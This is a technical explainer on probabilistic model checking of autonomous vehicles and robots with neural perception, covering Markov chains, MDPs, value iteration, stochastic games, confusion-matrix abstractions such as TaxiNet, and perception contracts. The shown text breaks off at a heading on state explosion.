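# Probabilistic model checking of autonomous systems with learned perception under attack

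## What does a probabilistic model checker compute?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to behave in a particular way. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with random transitions between them and specifies a property, such as "the car hits the obstacle". A program called a model checker then computes the probability of that property. Two open-source checkers, PRISM and Storm, are widely used in the field. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, the first algorithms for it were developed in the 1980s to verify that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers later applied the technique to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and satellites, and more recently to robots and other autonomous systems.

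Most autonomous systems run in a closed loop. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera takes an image, and a perception network (a neural network trained to recognise things) uses it to estimate the state of the world, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. A planner or controller picks an action based on that estimate. The action and the car's physics determine its next position, where the camera takes another image. The controller acts on the estimate even when it is wrong, so one misreading affects where the car is and what the camera points at a moment later.

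Suppose a car driving towards a stationary obstacle gets three looks at it before it is too late to stop. At each look the network detects the obstacle with probability 0.9, and a single detection is enough for the car to stop in time. The car collides only if all three looks fail. If the looks are independent, that happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Testing the network alone would give only the 0.9. The collision probability of 0.001 also depends on how many looks the car gets, what the controller does with a detection, and whether a miss at one look makes a miss at the next more likely. Suppose low sun blinds the camera for the whole approach on one drive in ten, and the network never errs otherwise. Its accuracy over all the images is still 90%, but the car now collides with probability 0.1, a hundred times as often. Deliberate attacks make accuracy on ordinary images an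 even poorer guide to collision risk, because an attacker looks for the rare failures. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that the network gets it wrong, often by a change too slight for a person to notice, such as a small shift in many pixel values. Counting how many single images an attacker can spoil does not give the collision risk either, because the risk depends on when in the approach the spoiled image arrives and whether later looks can make up for it.

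### Markov chains and linear equations

The braking example is a Markov chain, the simplest model that a checker accepts. A Markov chain has a set of states, a starting state, and, for every pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. Labels such as "collision" mark the states that matter. The next state depends only on the current one, so anything about the past that affects the future has to be part of the state. The car's chain has five states: first look, second look, third look, stopped, and collision. Each look leads to "stopped" with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it leads to the next look or, after the third, to "collision".

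The basic quantity is a reachability probability: the chance that a run starting in state s ever enters a set of target states. Call it x(s). It equals 1 in a target state and 0 in any state that has no path to a target. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

With "collision" as the target, the third look gives 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1. The second look gives 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, and the first gives 0.001, the same number as before.

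That chain has no loops, so working backwards is enough. The equations are more useful when a chain has loops. A tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, describes a machine that tries to complete a task. In one version, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and sends the machine back to the start with probability 0.6. The probability x of eventually succeeding is the infinite sum 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.3 + 0.6² · 0.3 + …, but we can find it without adding the terms by solving x = 0.3 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.75.

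A state that only returns to itself yields the equation x = x, which any number satisfies. The checker therefore first searches the graph for states that cannot reach the target and sets their values to 0. This search depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

### Markov decision processes and schedulers

A Markov chain needs a probability for every transition, and the modeller often doesn't have one. Nobody knows how likely an unfamiliar environment is to behave in a particular way, and it makes no sense to assign probabilities to the choices of a controller that hasn't been designed yet. A Markov decision process (MDP) leaves such choices open. Each state s has a set of available actions, and each action a has its own distribution δ(s, a) over next states. In the example of Forejt and colleagues, the machine can attempt its task in two ways. The safe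 procedure has the probabilities just given, while the risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails permanently.

The probability of success is defined only once a scheduler settles the choice. A scheduler is a function from the history of the run so far to an available action, or to a probability distribution over the available actions. Once the modeller fixes a scheduler, the MDP becomes a Markov chain again. "Always safe" gives a success probability of 0.75, and "always risky" gives 0.5.

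A checker reports the minimum and maximum over all schedulers, including those that choose at random or use the full history. There are infinitely many schedulers, but for reachability, some scheduler that always makes the same choice in the same state attains the maximum, and another attains the minimum. The machine has only two such schedulers, so its maximum is 0.75 and its minimum is 0.5.

Whether the maximum or minimum probability of success matters depends on who makes the choices. If the designer makes them, the maximum is the best that any controller can achieve, and the scheduler that attains it is an optimal controller. If the choices are outside the designer's control, only the minimum is guaranteed. For an unwanted event, the roles swap. The probability of a collision is guaranteed to be below 0.001, whatever the environment does, only if the *maximum* collision probability is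 below 0.001.

### Value iteration

For the maximum, the averaging equation gains one symbol:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′)

For the minimum probability, "min" replaces "max" in the equations. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves these equations exactly, but it often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The usual method is value iteration. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others, substitutes those values into the right-hand side of the equations, and repeats with the result. After n rounds, x(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the target within n steps.

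Forejt and colleagues work this through for the machine. Starting up takes one step and an attempt takes another.

| Round | Value at the start | Value just before an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.7176 | 0.7176 |
| 23 | 0.74849 | 0.74909 |

With one step left, the risky procedure is better, with a success probability of 0.5 against 0.3 for the safe one. With three steps left, the safe procedure is better, because a restart still leaves time for a risky attempt, which raises the success probability to 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.6. The best scheduler therefore has to track the number of steps left when there is a deadline, but can always choose the safe procedure when there is none.

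Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, the machine's iteration stops at round 23, where the value at the start is 0.74849. The true value is 0.75, so the error is 0.00151, which is larger than the threshold. The error is harmless here, but in a model whose probabilities converge slowly, the changes can become tiny while the answer is still far off. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, until about a decade ago value iteration in the popular checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound rule for stopping. This matters for safety because an iteration that approaches a collision probability from below understates the risk if it stops early.

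*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem affects practical benchmarks and adds a second iteration that tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. For the machine, that probability after 23 steps is at most 0.6¹¹, about 0.0036, so the true maximum lies between 0.7485 and 0.7485 + 0.0036 = 0.7521. Running more rounds narrows this range.

The precision setting can change the result considerably. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a Storm tutorial, models a children's board game with 22,469 states and finds a maximum winning probability of 0.6314. With the precision loosened from one in a million to 0.1, the same query returns 0.5815. The tutorial also times three methods. Ordinary value iteration took 0.015 seconds. Optimistic value iteration, a variant with guaranteed error bounds, took 0.018 seconds, so the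 guarantee added little time on this model. Policy iteration, which took 0.24 seconds, starts from an arbitrary scheduler, solves the resulting chain, switches to any action that does better, and repeats until nothing improves.

### Stochastic games

In an MDP, one scheduler resolves every open choice. This is poorly suited to a controller and an opponent with opposite goals, because taking a single maximum or minimum over all choices treats them as cooperating. A stochastic game divides the choices between players. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there.

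Suppose an opponent decides before each attempt whether to jam it. Jamming cuts the safe procedure's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises its chance of permanent failure from 0.1 to 0.3, but doesn't affect the risky procedure. An analyst who treats this as an MDP gets a maximum success probability of 0.75, where the opponent never jams, and a minimum of 0.25, where the opponent always jams and the controller always uses the safe procedure. Neither is a sensible forecast. In the game, the controller sees the jamming and switches to the risky procedure, which guarantees a success probability of 0.5. It can't guarantee more, because against constant jamming, making one safe attempt before switching to the risky procedure gives only 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.4.

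The value of the game is the highest probability that the controller can secure against every strategy of the opponent:

value = sup over controller strategies of inf over opponent strategies of Pr(success)

"Sup" and "inf" can be read as maximum and minimum. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) explains that their order makes no difference in turn-based games, so the opponent can limit the controller to exactly the value that the controller can guarantee.

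Players may also move at the same time, in what is called a concurrent game, and a good strategy may then have to be random. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with a standard example, matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player who predictably shows heads will lose to an opponent who has noticed, so the optimal strategy for both is to show each face at random, half the time.

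### Two meanings of "adversary"

Forejt and colleagues call a scheduler an "adversary", as do many papers in the field. PRISM's manual page *The P operator* lists policy, strategy, scheduler and adversary as names for the same thing. The term doesn't imply malice, and it also covers a scheduler that does everything possible to make the machine succeed.

In computer security, an adversary, or attacker, is a person or program that deliberately alters a system's inputs, data or components. The 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses the word in this sense when it describes MDPs for security, where the open choices represent an adversary's possible actions. In such a model, the worst scheduler is the strongest attack. The survey's early example is a study that computed unexpected sequences of calls to a programming interface, each designed to work out the value of a PIN. But a scheduler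 can also represent the weather or the order in which two processors finish, and a model with no scheduler can still include an attacker, for instance as a fixed 5% chance that an image has been tampered with.

Schedulers may also base their choices on the true state and the whole history of the run, which few attackers and no real controllers can do. If a modeller leaves the braking decision open in an ordinary MDP, the best scheduler brakes whenever an obstacle is really there, whatever the network reports, and the computed risk is unrealistically low. The modeller can avoid this by writing the controller into the model as a fixed function of the network's output, or by using a partially observable MDP, whose schedulers may use only what the system observes. No algorithm can decide every unbounded reachability question for partially observable MDPs, so tools compute upper and lower bounds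 instead. Volk and colleagues show the effect of limited observation on their board game by letting somebody secretly remove fruit before play begins. A player who could see everything would win with probability 0.6657, compared with 0.6599 for a player restricted to observations.

### Properties, models and tools

Checkers need properties in a formal language. The common core is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced for Markov chains in 1994 and Bianco and de Alfaro extended to MDPs a year later. Its central operator, P, puts a bound on the probability that a run satisfies some condition over time. "P<0.01 [ F collision ]" states that the probability of ever reaching a collision is below 0.01. For the braking car at its first look, the main conditions have these probabilities:

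| Condition | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X stopped | the car has stopped in the next state | 0.9 |
| F collision | the car eventually collides | 0.001 |
| F<=2 stopped | the car stops within two steps | 0.99 |
| G !collision | the car never collides | 0.999 |
| !collision U stopped | the car eventually stops, with no collision before that | 0.999 |

In an MDP, the bound must hold for every scheduler. The user writes Pmin=? or Pmax=? to get the minimum or maximum probability instead of a yes or no. For games, the user lists the cooperating players in a prefix. In PRISM's extension for games, "<<1>> Pmax=? [ F success ]" means the highest probability of success that player 1 can ensure, whatever the other players do. The same operators can express security properties, such as detecting an intrusion before it does damage.

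The model itself is a short program. In PRISM's language, one line holds most of the braking example:

```
[] !stopped & missed<3 -> 0.9:(stopped'=true) + 0.1:(missed'=missed+1);
```

The part before the arrow is a guard, a condition that must hold for the line to apply. Here, the car must not have stopped and must have missed fewer than three times. The part after the arrow lists the possible updates with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value, as PRISM's *Commands* explains, and PRISM reports an error if the probabilities don't add up to 1. If we define a collision as "missed=3", the query P=? [ F missed=3 ] returns 0.001. If the guards of several commands hold in the same state of an MDP, the choice between those commands is nondeterministic.

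PRISM, which reached version 4.11 in October 2026, handles Markov chains, MDPs and several related models. PRISM-games adds turn-based and concurrent stochastic games. Storm, at version 1.13.0 since May 2026, accepts models written in PRISM's language and other formats, and its developers have concentrated on speed.

Size is a constant difficulty for all of them because every extra variable multiplies the number of states. Three variables with a hundred values each already make a million states. Models with a regular structure can be much larger. The 2025 survey mentions Markov chains of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, which the checker could store compactly because many of their transitions follow the same pattern. Regular structure doesn't help as much with camera images. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different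 values, which is too many for any checker to list as states. Most modellers therefore replace the camera and the network with a perception abstraction, a small model that gives the possible outputs in each true state and usually their probabilities. The probabilities typically come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network reported each possible state when a given one was true.

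## How does a perception network's output become a transition?

The usual perception abstraction is a map, written α, from the true state s to a probability distribution over the states that the network might report:

α(s, ŝ) = Pr[the network reports ŝ when the true state is s]

The same image always produces the same output from the network, so the randomness comes from variation in the images. An aircraft two metres to the left of a taxiway's centre line may photograph it at noon, in rain or with dirt on the lens, and the network may get some of these pictures right and others wrong. So α(s, ŝ) is the share of pictures taken in state s that produce the output ŝ.

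An engineer can estimate α from a confusion matrix without access to the network's weights. The size of the matrix depends only on the number of states, so it does not grow with the number of network parameters.

### Counting TaxiNet's errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its perception network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees.

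A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distances into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the headings into three (straight, left and right). An industrial partner supplied 11,108 labelled images. For heading, the confusion matrix looks like this:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
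|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4748 | 2139 | 148 | 7035 |
| Left | 91 | 2010 | 0 | 2101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1017 | 1972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives α. For an aircraft that is heading straight, the network reports "straight" with probability 4748/7035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 2139/7035 = 0.304 and "right" with probability 148/7035 = 0.021. In PRISM's language, with 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right, that row becomes one command:

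```
[] he=0 -> 4748/7035:(he_est'=0) + 2139/7035:(he_est'=1) + 148/7035:(he_est'=2);
```

The command changes only he_est, the reported heading. The true heading, he, is a separate variable, and a perception error is a state in which the two differ. Two more commands cover the other rows of the table, and five cover the classes of distance. The full program adds a counter that makes the commands run in a repeating sequence: the distance estimate, the heading estimate, the controller, and the aircraft's movement.

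Overall, the network gets the heading class right for 70% of the images and the distance class for 62%, but its accuracy varies widely between classes. It classifies a left heading correctly with probability 0.957 but a right heading with probability only 0.516, which Păsăreanu and colleagues think may be due to the position of the camera. When the aircraft is slightly left of the line, the network outputs "centre" 63% of the time. It never output "right" for an image of a left-heading aircraft, so that error has probability 0 in the model, although 2,101 images can't rule it out.

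### From a wrong estimate to a wrong turn

An estimate affects the aircraft only through the controller. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already given the general rule for building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix and a controller:

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ), summed over every report ŝ that makes the controller move the system from s to s′

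Reports that lead to the same action merge into one transition, so an error that doesn't change the action has no effect on the result.

Take an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight. TaxiNet's controller turns it right if the network reports that it is heading left while on the centre line, or that it is left of the line and not heading right. The network reports "centre" with probability 0.842 and "left of the line" with probability 0.010, so the probability of a right turn is

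0.842 · 0.304 + 0.010 · (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

An aircraft that is exactly where it should be therefore turns right about one time in four. It turns left with probability 0.121 and goes straight with probability 0.614.

The partner wanted guarantees about two errors: leaving the taxiway, which means being more than 8 metres from the centre line, and turning more than 35 degrees away from it. The model marks each with the value −1:

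```
P=? [ F cte=-1 ]
P=? [ F he=-1 ]
```

No test image shows either error, and the network never outputs one. The aircraft can still reach an error state, for example by turning right when it is already heading right.

The model runs for a fixed number of steps, N, which allows N − 1 moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the results as curves without giving the numerical values, but their paper includes the program, which is small enough to work through by hand. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and heading straight, it leaves the taxiway within three moves with probability 0.009 and turns too far with probability 0.017. Within nine moves, the probability is about 0.07 for leaving the taxiway and 0.09 for turning too far.

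Almost all of that 0.009 comes from one sequence of mistakes. The aircraft turns right from the centre line (0.266), fails to correct and carries on to the far right (0.199), and fails to correct again (0.172), which gives a product of 0.0091. The same sequence on the left has a probability of about 0.00006 because the network is much better at recognising a left heading, a difference that the overall accuracy of 70% does not show. A developer with a limited budget for new training images should therefore collect pictures of aircraft heading right.

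The 7% chance of leaving the taxiway in nine moves depends on a simple controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's movement, both of which Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote themselves. In that model, a single turn takes the aircraft from one distance class to the next. The figure is therefore not an accident rate for a real aircraft, but they show that the calculation is feasible. On a laptop, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway for N = 30, in a version of the model with a run-time check that rejects doubtful images. Other queries took about as long.

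### What the tables leave out

Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the distance and heading estimates as independent, with the program drawing each from its own table. But both estimates come from the same image, and glare that spoils one may well spoil the other. For a centred aircraft heading straight, the distance estimate is wrong with probability 0.158 and the heading estimate with probability 0.325. If the errors are independent, both estimates are wrong with probability 0.051. The two tables alone allow any value from 0, if the errors never coincide, to 0.158, if every distance error comes with a heading error.

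Ignoring the connection between distance and heading errors could make the computed risk either too high or too low. If the network classifies a centred, straight aircraft as right of the line and heading left, the two errors cancel out, because those estimates imply that the aircraft is already on its way back and the controller doesn't steer. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that a single table for distance and heading together would be more precise. But it would have 15 rows and 225 entries instead of 34, and only 398 images show an aircraft on the far left, which would have to be divided among three headings.

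The chain also draws a new report at every step, independently of the last one. This assumption failed for the braking car in low sun. One remedy is to use a separate table for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this with a map α_e for each environment condition e, which gives each condition its own Markov chain. For the braking car, the collision probability would be 1 in the low-sun chain and 0 in the other. Weighting these by how often each condition occurs gives 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, the correct answer. This works only for conditions that the modeller has thought to separate, and each chain still has independent errors from one image to the next.

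The checker therefore proves that if the network errs at the rates in the table, independently at each step, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves with probability 0.009. It does not establish that the network will err this way in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but these rest on the same assumption that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet.

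### Tables that fit the planner's task

An ordinary confusion matrix treats all images of a class alike, but the consequences of an error depend on when it happens. The 2021 paper by Badithela and colleagues shows this with a car that must stop just before a stretch of sidewalk if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. The network reports "pedestrian", "object" or "empty" at every step. In the paper's illustrative table, it labels a pedestrian "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "empty" with probability 3/15.

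A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. The controller slows down for objects too, so at the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "object" will do. Only at the last step must the network get it right. The car therefore stops correctly with probability

(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

(The paper prints 0.895, which is a misprint.) Mistaking a pedestrian for an object is harmless nine times and disastrous the tenth.

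A common piece of advice is to tune a safety-critical network for recall, which here is the share of real pedestrians that it detects. Higher recall usually comes with lower precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. In the same example, Badithela and colleagues found that raising recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop for an object or an empty sidewalk, so no setting was best for both requirements.

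*Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, a second paper by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, changes the tables in two ways. The first is to use a separate confusion matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, up to 100 metres. A network usually detects near objects better than far ones, and a single table averages the two. With separate tables, the chain uses the one for the car's current distance from the object, so the error rates change as the car approaches.

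Second, Badithela and colleagues labeled each image with the set of true propositions from the planner's own logic, such as "there is a pedestrian in this band", and counted once per image. An image with a pedestrian and a trash can in the band has the label {pedestrian, obstacle}. An ordinary confusion matrix counts every missed person in a crowd as a separate error, but a planner that stops for any pedestrian doesn't need to know how many there are. With the new labels, the pedestrian proposition counts as detected if the network finds at least one person.

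Both changes were tested on YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, with street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%) and reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained one (27%). This difference affects the car's computed probability of meeting its safety requirements. With a maximum speed of 1, the lowest tested, that probability was only around 20%. At low speeds, splitting an ordinary matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability. Proposition labels also gave higher probabilities than class labels.

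These results are poor for a car. Badithela and colleagues attribute them to the detector, which used a single camera, had been trained on a different dataset, and did not track objects from one image to the next, so each image was a new chance to miss an object. With randomly generated tables in which the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians, the probability of meeting the requirements was close to 1.

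Badithela and colleagues describe the new tables as less conservative, meaning that the computed probability of safe behaviour is higher. The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The tables remove two known distortions, but nobody had compared the results with a real vehicle, and the model still assumes a static scene and perfect knowledge of where objects are. The model is also optimistic in one respect, because the tables leave out detections of things that nobody had annotated, so the modelled car never stops for a pedestrian who isn't there.

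### Lists of possible outputs

Another kind of perception abstraction gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of outputs that the network might produce, without assigning them probabilities. The choice within the set is nondeterministic, and safety has to hold for every choice. If M(x) contains everything the network can output in state x, in every environment under consideration, and the rest of the model is right, then a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state also holds for the real system. The proof doesn't depend on how often each error occurs or whether one error makes the next more likely.

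The difficulty is choosing the sets. If they are too small, the network's outputs fall outside them, and if they are too large, the proof fails. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, start from the safety requirement and work backwards. Their main example is a simulated electric car that must stay in a lane four metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, from which the software estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The method has three steps:

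1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into a grid of up to 160 cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear function from the true values to the estimates. This captures systematic bias, such as always placing the car too far left.
3. Find the estimate nearest to that line that would make the controller violate the requirement, and let M(x) be a ball around the line that stops just short of it.

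The car's tracking error, which combines its distance from the lane centre and its heading error, must never grow from one step to the next, so the sets contain the errors that the controller can tolerate. The model is safe by construction, and Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this by running CBMC, a checker for C programs, on the controller's code with M in place of the network.

What remains open is whether the network's outputs stay inside M. Hsieh and colleagues consider a proof of this out of reach, because nobody can write down exactly how weather, lighting and road surface affect an image. They measure it instead. The precision of a cell is the probability that an output falls inside M, a different quantity from the precision of a classifier. With N test images in the cell and a measured fraction p̂, the true fraction p satisfies

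p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 300 images and δ = 0.1, the true fraction is at most 0.062 below the measured one.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that precision exceeded 90% in several cells of the finest grid. Precision was higher when the test covered only two-lane roads instead of three types of road, but it fell to almost zero near the lane centre. A perfectly centred car has no tracking error, so any misreading that makes it steer increases the error and violates the requirement. The tolerable set therefore shrinks to almost a single point, which the network's output almost never matches. A robot that drives between rows of crops showed the same pattern. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a centred car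 is in no danger. That is reasonable as engineering, but the car spends much of its time near the centre, where the proof doesn't apply to the real network.

Precision measures how often the assumption behind the proof holds in the sampled data, so a precision of 90% is not a 90% probability of safety. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it that way because they sampled positions and environments uniformly, which is not how a car encounters them. The probability of staying inside M also falls with the number of steps. If each output falls inside M with probability 0.9, independently, ten in a row do so with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. But an output outside M may still be safe, so calculating the probability of a crash requires a further model.

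Later work calls such a set-valued map a perception contract and separates its two conditions. Conformance means that the network's outputs lie in M(x), and correctness means that the system stays safe for every output in M(x). *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML Enabled Systems* (2023) describes algorithms that learn contracts from a finite set of images, again for lane tracking and crop rows, and reports that the contracts also fitted new images well. Even so, conformance is still checked empirically, and the system can become unsafe when conformance fails. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) took 45 simulated driving scenarios in which perception errors led to safety violations, and used contracts learned from data to correct the estimates as the car drove. The car stayed safe in 33 scenarios. They attribute the other 12 outcomes to learned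 contracts that didn't fully cover the true states behind the network's outputs.

### Choosing between probabilities and sets

The two kinds of abstraction suit different errors. A set works for a lane estimate that is usually off by a few centimetres, because the controller can tolerate any error of that size, but it does not work for a missed obstacle. For the braking car, M must contain both "detected" and "missed" whenever there is an obstacle ahead. Nothing then rules out three misses in a row, so the checker can show only that a collision is possible. Similarly, if we keep the non-zero entries of TaxiNet's tables but discard the probabilities, the checker can show only that the aircraft can leave the taxiway in three moves. To show that such an event is unlikely, the model needs the probabilities in α.

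Attacks shift the advantage from probabilistic models to set-valued ones, because error rates measured on ordinary images no longer apply. A set-valued proof still holds as long as every output stays inside M, whatever pattern of errors the attacker chooses. But tests on ordinary images give little evidence that an attacker can't push an output outside M.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) tries to combine the strengths of both. It treats the distribution of environments as unknown, builds a perception abstraction from sample runs of the system, and uses that abstraction to derive a safety guarantee. It then tests the guarantee against the conditions of a deployment.

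## How are planning, control and whole missions added to the model?

A confusion matrix describes only the step from the true state to the estimate. The model must also include the controller, the vehicle's movement and the order in which these steps happen. In PRISM's language, any command may run once its guard holds, so the modeller has to write the order into the guards to prevent, for example, an aircraft from steering by an image that its camera hasn't taken yet.

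The usual device is a program counter, an extra variable that records which part of the cycle comes next. Every command tests the counter in its guard and changes it in its update. These four commands, shortened from the TaxiNet program of Păsăreanu and colleagues, cover one cycle (the dots stand for the other possible estimates):

```
[] pc=1 & cte=0 -> 0.148:(cte_est'=2)&(pc'=2) + ...;
[] pc=2 & he=0  -> 0.675:(he_est'=0)&(pc'=3) + ...;
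[] pc=3 & cte_est=2 & he_est=0 -> (a'=1)&(pc'=4);
[] pc=4 & cte=0 & he=0 & a=1   -> (cte'=1)&(he'=1)&(pc'=0);
```

For the distance class (cte), 0 means centre, 1 left and 2 right. For the heading (he) and the action (a), 0 means straight, 1 left and 2 right. The value pc=0 is reserved for an optional check of the image.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight, but the network places it to the right of the line:

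| pc | Step | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance estimate | "right of the line" (wrong) | 0.148 |
| 2 | Heading estimate | "straight" (correct) | 0.675 |
| 3 | Controller | turn left | 1 |
| 4 | Movement | left of the line, heading left | 1 |

This path has probability 0.148 · 0.675 = 0.100. The controller followed its rule but steered a well-placed aircraft off the line. The next cycle starts from the new true state, so it uses different rows of the tables. TaxiNet is good at recognising a left heading, so the aircraft straightens up with probability 0.972. With probability 0.028 it carries on to the far left, and with probability 0.00004 it turns left again and exceeds the permitted angle.

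PRISM measures time limits in transitions, not cycles. A TaxiNet cycle takes five transitions in this encoding, so a property with the bound "F<=20" would cover only four cycles. The program uses a separate variable to count cycles.

### Modules that move together

Larger models have one module for each component, and PRISM joins them by parallel composition. The model's state is the values of all the modules' variables. A module can read any variable but change only its own. Modules normally move one at a time, but commands that share an action label have to run together.

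PRISM's manual page *Composition and synchronisation* illustrates synchronisation with two modules that both start in state 0. On the shared action, the first moves to state 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. Both move with probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, only the first with 0.18, only the second with 0.08, and neither with 0.02. Multiplying the probabilities treats the two moves as independent. If fog hides pedestrians and also makes the road slippery, the detector and the road need a shared weather variable, or the model will leave out the connection.

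Modules that share actions can also block each other. In the manual's example, if only one module has moved, each needs an action that the other can't take. PRISM then adds a transition from that state to itself, so the run stays there forever. A run that gets stuck before an accident counts as a run without an accident, so this modelling mistake can make a system look safe.

In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) checked their model for such deadlocks and found none. Their robot treats strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light, which is harmful to people's eyes. Separate state machines represent a person, the robot and the object detector, and all three advance on a shared clock tick. The person may wander from more than 7 metres away to within 3 metres, which counts as an injury in the model.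 The robot pauses if the detector reports a person.

Without a working detector, the probability of an injury while the robot changes rows is above 0.1. A detector that notices a person with probability 0.4 beyond 7 metres and 0.7 between 3 and 7 metres reduces the risk about tenfold. One that succeeds with probability 0.99 in both ranges reduces it about a hundredfold. Adam and colleagues assumed these detection probabilities rather than measuring them. The results can help a designer decide how good a detector to buy, but they don't predict how many people will be injured.

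### Fixed, undecided and trained planners

A planner that follows a fixed rule is modeled as a set of deterministic commands, each with a single update. TaxiNet's controller has nine such commands. Their guards use the estimates cte_est and he_est but not the true values, so the controller can act only on the network's output.

If the designer hasn't chosen a rule yet, the modeller can remove the estimates from the guards and allow all three actions whenever pc=3, which turns the chain into an MDP. For TaxiNet, the minimum probability of an error would be 0 and the maximum 1. A scheduler that always goes straight on keeps the aircraft on the line, because nothing in this simple model pushes it off course, while one that turns left twice exceeds the permitted angle. Such a model is a starting point for computing a good controller, but is of little use for judging the safety of an existing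 one.

Many planners are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The result is a policy π, usually a neural network, that takes a state and returns an action. Nobody has written down its rules, so there is nothing to copy into PRISM's language. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that gets round this by querying the network while it builds the model:

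1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the policy, which returns an action.
3. Add the states to which that action can lead, with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until there are none left.

The policy induces a Markov chain with transition probabilities P(s, s′) = δ(s, π(s))(s′), which Storm checks like any other chain. If the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, the chain describes its behaviour in the model exactly. COOL-MC needs only the policy network's outputs, so the architecture doesn't matter.

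This formula assumes that the policy sees the true state. With learned perception, it sees an estimate ŝ, and the perception abstraction α enters the sum:

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, ŝ) · δ(s, π(ŝ))(s′), summed over all reports ŝ

An attacker who alters the input changes ŝ and may thereby change the action.

COOL-MC can also handle a sensor that is merely imprecise. In one example, a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the model allows every action that the policy would choose at any of them. The result is an MDP, for which Storm computes the best and worst cases.

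Model checking a trained policy can reveal weaknesses that its reward does not show. In *COOL-MC*, a later study with the same tool, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget. The policy violated the safety requirement with probability 3.5%, while the lowest probability achievable in the same model is 0%, so training had not found the safest policy. Gross made up the bridges' deterioration rates, so the 3.5% is not an estimate for real bridges.

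### State explosion

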